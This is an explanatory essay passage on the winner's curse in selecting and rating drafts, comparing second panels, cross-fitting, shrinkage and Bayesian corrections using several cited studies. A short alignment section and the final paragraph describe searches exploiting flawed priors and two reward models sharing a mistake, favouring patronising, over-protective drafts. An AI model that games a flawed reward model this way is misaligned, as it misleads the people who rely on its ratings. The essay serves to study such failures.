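Everyone who joins the second panel could have joined the first. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Valuing Winners* that how to use people depends on what the decision maker wants to know, and they distinguish three quantities. In the running example, the winner's rating exceeds its own target value by 0.62 points, but exceeds the target value of the truly best draft by only 0.37 points. The difference, about a quarter of a point, is the regret, or what people lose by adopting the wrong draft. A correction made after the choice can fix the first two numbers, but it can't recover that loss.

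Using more people to choose does reduce the regret. With 18 raters in the running example, the winner's target value averages 4.72 if all of them choose and 4.62 if nine choose and the other nine check the result. Getting a publicly credible estimate therefore lowers the winner's quality by a tenth of a point. That loss may well be acceptable if people will rely on the published rating, but someone who cares only about getting the best statement should let everyone choose.

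Cross-fitting is a compromise in which the organisers split the 18 people into two groups, have each group rate the other's favourite, and average the two ratings. They can still adopt the draft that all 18 rated highest, but the two groups may have different favourites, and the adopted draft may be neither of them. In the running example, the average would be about 4.62, which slightly understates the 4.72 that people actually get.

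Berman and colleagues compared such methods in simulations and found none that was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting had the smallest bias when the options were nearly equal, and no correction was needed when one was clearly better. Some simulations were based on a commercial platform for website experiments, where 82 percent of the tested versions made no difference. In these, cross-fitting usually had the smallest bias, and shrinkage had the smallest typical error when there were few versions. Choosing by the uncorrected averages of all the data always gave the lowest regret.

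Hu and Tang's loops show the same drawback. Some runs used half of the selection questions to pick a rewrite and the other half to confirm that it was better than the current version. These runs ended 1.6 points below the ordinary ones on average, a difference that chance could explain, but in one setting they ended 6.4 points below. The second half was also a fresh test only in the first round, because the loop reused the same questions in every later round.

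#### Errors that a second panel repeats

A second panel from the same public shares that public's hasty reactions, so the two panels could agree closely and seem to confirm the rating when both are wrong. In the earlier example where some first reactions disappear after reflection, the winner is rated 0.75 points above people's considered opinion of it. A second panel would reveal 0.62 points of that error but not the other 0.13, which shrinkage would also leave uncorrected.

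### Repeating the check until a draft passes

A second panel gives an unbiased rating only if the organisers accept and report whatever it finds. Suppose they require the winner to average at least 5 from nine new raters, and its target value is 4.6. The winner will pass about 21 percent of the time, and when it does, its second rating will average 5.28. That is 0.68 points too high, slightly more than the overrating the second panel was meant to remove.

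If a draft fails, the organisers may try another one with a new panel. If they test up to five drafts, each with a target value of 4.6, at least one passes about 70 percent of the time. The public then hears that an independent panel confirmed a rating of about 5.3. Each panel is independent of the drafting and the first ratings, but the organisers use its result to decide which draft to announce, so that result is part of the selection.

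Testing the same draft again has the same effect. If three panels give it 4.4, 4.7 and 5.1, the best estimate uses all three, which average 4.73. An organiser who reports only the 5.1 has kept the luckiest result. To avoid this, the organisers could decide in advance how many panels to hold and publish every rating, including those of failed drafts. They could also hold one more panel after a draft passes and report that panel's rating, whatever it is.

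### Does Bayesian reasoning remove the curse?

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which describes how good drafts tend to be, and updates it with the ratings. Shrinkage is the simplest case. Smith and Winkler recommend a hierarchical version, which estimates the prior from the whole set of options. The statistician Andrew Gelman worked on the problem independently and published a paper on it with two colleagues in 2007. In July 2026 he wrote that his paper and Smith and Winkler's both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis. He regards the curse as excessive optimism about a choice, not as a sign that the choice was bad.

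He also considered estimating the bias with a bootstrap. The simplest version simulates new panels as if the observed ratings were the true values, measures how overrated the simulated winners are, and subtracts that amount from the real winner's rating. In the running example, this would remove only about 0.51 of the 0.62 points, because observed ratings are more spread out than true values, and the curse is smaller when the options are more spread out.

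The Bayesian claim is stronger than the simple bootstrap's. If the prior and the error variances are correct, the corrected rating needs no further adjustment for selection, however many drafts competed. In the running example, drafts rated 5.25 have an average target value of about 4.62. If one of them wins, we learn only that the other drafts were rated lower, which doesn't change its expected target value. Mudd and colleagues prove this for experiments that each test a different change.

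They also give a case where even a Bayesian has to correct for selection, which is when a company tests one change many times and estimates its effect only from the tests that succeeded. This is like an organiser reporting only the 5.1. Selection on a second measure causes a different problem. In Mudd and colleagues' simulations, products had to do well on two related measures to be selected, but the analysis used only one. Ordinary shrinkage then shrank the estimates too much, because it ignored the good result on the other measure.

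#### The reply from AI alignment

People in AI alignment often reply that the prior and the error variances will contain mistakes, and that a wide search will find drafts that benefit from them. A draft can win because its rating is too high or because the correction to its rating is too small, and both become more likely as the search covers more drafts.

Suppose the organisers believe that the reliability is 0.5 when it is really 0.3. With 16 drafts, shrinkage reduces the winner's overrating from 0.87 points to 0.25. With 1,000 drafts, the overrating falls from 1.60 points to 0.46. The remaining error grows slowly with the number of drafts, but in both cases the corrected rating is much more accurate than the original.

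A mistake about only a few drafts can be worse. Suppose 2 percent of drafts are confusing in a way that raises the standard deviation of their error from 0.5 to 1.2, and the organisers don't know this. Among 16 drafts, a confusing one wins about 6 percent of the time. Among 1,000, it wins more than half the time. If a confusing winner is rated 6.6, the organisers will correct the rating to 5.3, but the draft's expected target value is only about 4.4.

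A Bayesian can answer that the prior should allow for this possibility. A hierarchical model could let error variances differ between drafts and use the raters' disagreements to estimate which drafts are confusing. This would help, but the organisers would have to think of the possibility first, and nine ratings are too few to estimate one draft's error variance well. The critics would add that the larger model can contain its own mistakes.

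Both kinds of failure occur in practice. Hu and Tang tested a Bayesian rule that took its prior from earlier runs and adopted a rewrite only if its corrected gain was positive. On one set of maths problems, where the prior came from a single run, the rule ended 5.7 points below adopting the rewrite that scored best. A wrong prior can also make people too sceptical. In Mudd and colleagues' simulations, ordinary shrinkage did worse than no correction when true effects had a very heavy tail, because it reduced the few excellent results as if they were luck.

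The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the Bayesian theorem assumes a correct prior and the reply is about what happens without one. Fresh raters can help test the prior. If second panels keep rating corrected winners lower than the correction predicted, the prior or the error variances are wrong, and the organisers can adjust them. One winner is too little to judge by, so a society that ratifies a single statement would have to test its correction on earlier or practice rounds.

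### When separate data don't help

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how badly a correction can fail when a model fills in results that nobody has observed. In the paper's examples, the curse is still large even though the model is accurate on ordinary cases and analysts use separate data to choose an option and to evaluate it.

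In the simplest example, an outcome depends on a dose between 0 and 1. It rises steadily to 1 at a dose of, say, 0.99, then drops to 0 at the full dose. An analyst has unlimited data from randomly assigned doses and fits a straight line through zero. The line's typical error is only about 0.06. But the line keeps rising, so the analyst picks the full dose, expects an outcome of 0.995 and gets 0. Fitting a second line to separate data doesn't help, because it comes out the same.

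Their second example concerns shrinkage. Suppose some trait raises refugees' chances of finding work by the same amount in cities A and B, and the choice of city makes no difference. Nearly all past refugees went to B, so the data can't show whether the trait matters in both cities or only in B. The analyst uses ridge regression, which pulls uncertain estimates toward zero, and it attributes half the effect to each explanation. It therefore predicts that people with little of the trait would do better in A and that sending them there would raise employment, although the real gain is zero. Again, a second sample has the same imbalance and produces the same prediction.

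Ridge regression is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis with a normal prior centred on zero, so this is close to a direct test of the dispute. The prior stabilises the estimates but also creates the false gain. The Bayesian theorem still holds, because such predictions would be right on average across imaginary worlds that fit the prior. But the analyst has to act in one world, and the usual checks don't reveal if the prior is misleading there.

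Bastani and colleagues also simulated a realistic version, with 43 locations and refugees whose characteristics matched published statistics. They generated the employment outcomes so that no assignment of refugees to locations could improve the overall rate. The standard methods still reported gains of around 60 percent, within the range of 22 to 75 percent that earlier studies claimed for real refugees. This doesn't prove that the claimed gains are false. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the earlier research teams produced new estimates that don't rely on such a model, to establish the gains properly.

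The mistake is common. Of 55 sampled papers from the journal *Management Science* that estimated the benefits of data-driven decisions, 53 relied on a model in this way.

These results support the critics' view that a search can exploit flaws that ordinary accuracy checks miss, but they don't show that second panels fail. Bastani and colleagues say that standard corrections can work when there are a limited number of options and everyone gets the same one, because the average observed outcome of each option is then an unbiased estimate. A panel that rates complete drafts meets these conditions.

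Replacing the second panel with a second reward model is risky because both models could make the same mistake. Suppose people prefer drafts that protect users more firmly, until the drafts become patronising, and almost no past drafts went that far. Two reward models trained on different people's ratings of those drafts could both predict that the most protective draft would be the most popular. Their agreement would not be evidence that people like it. To find out, the developer would need members of the public to read and rate the winning draft.
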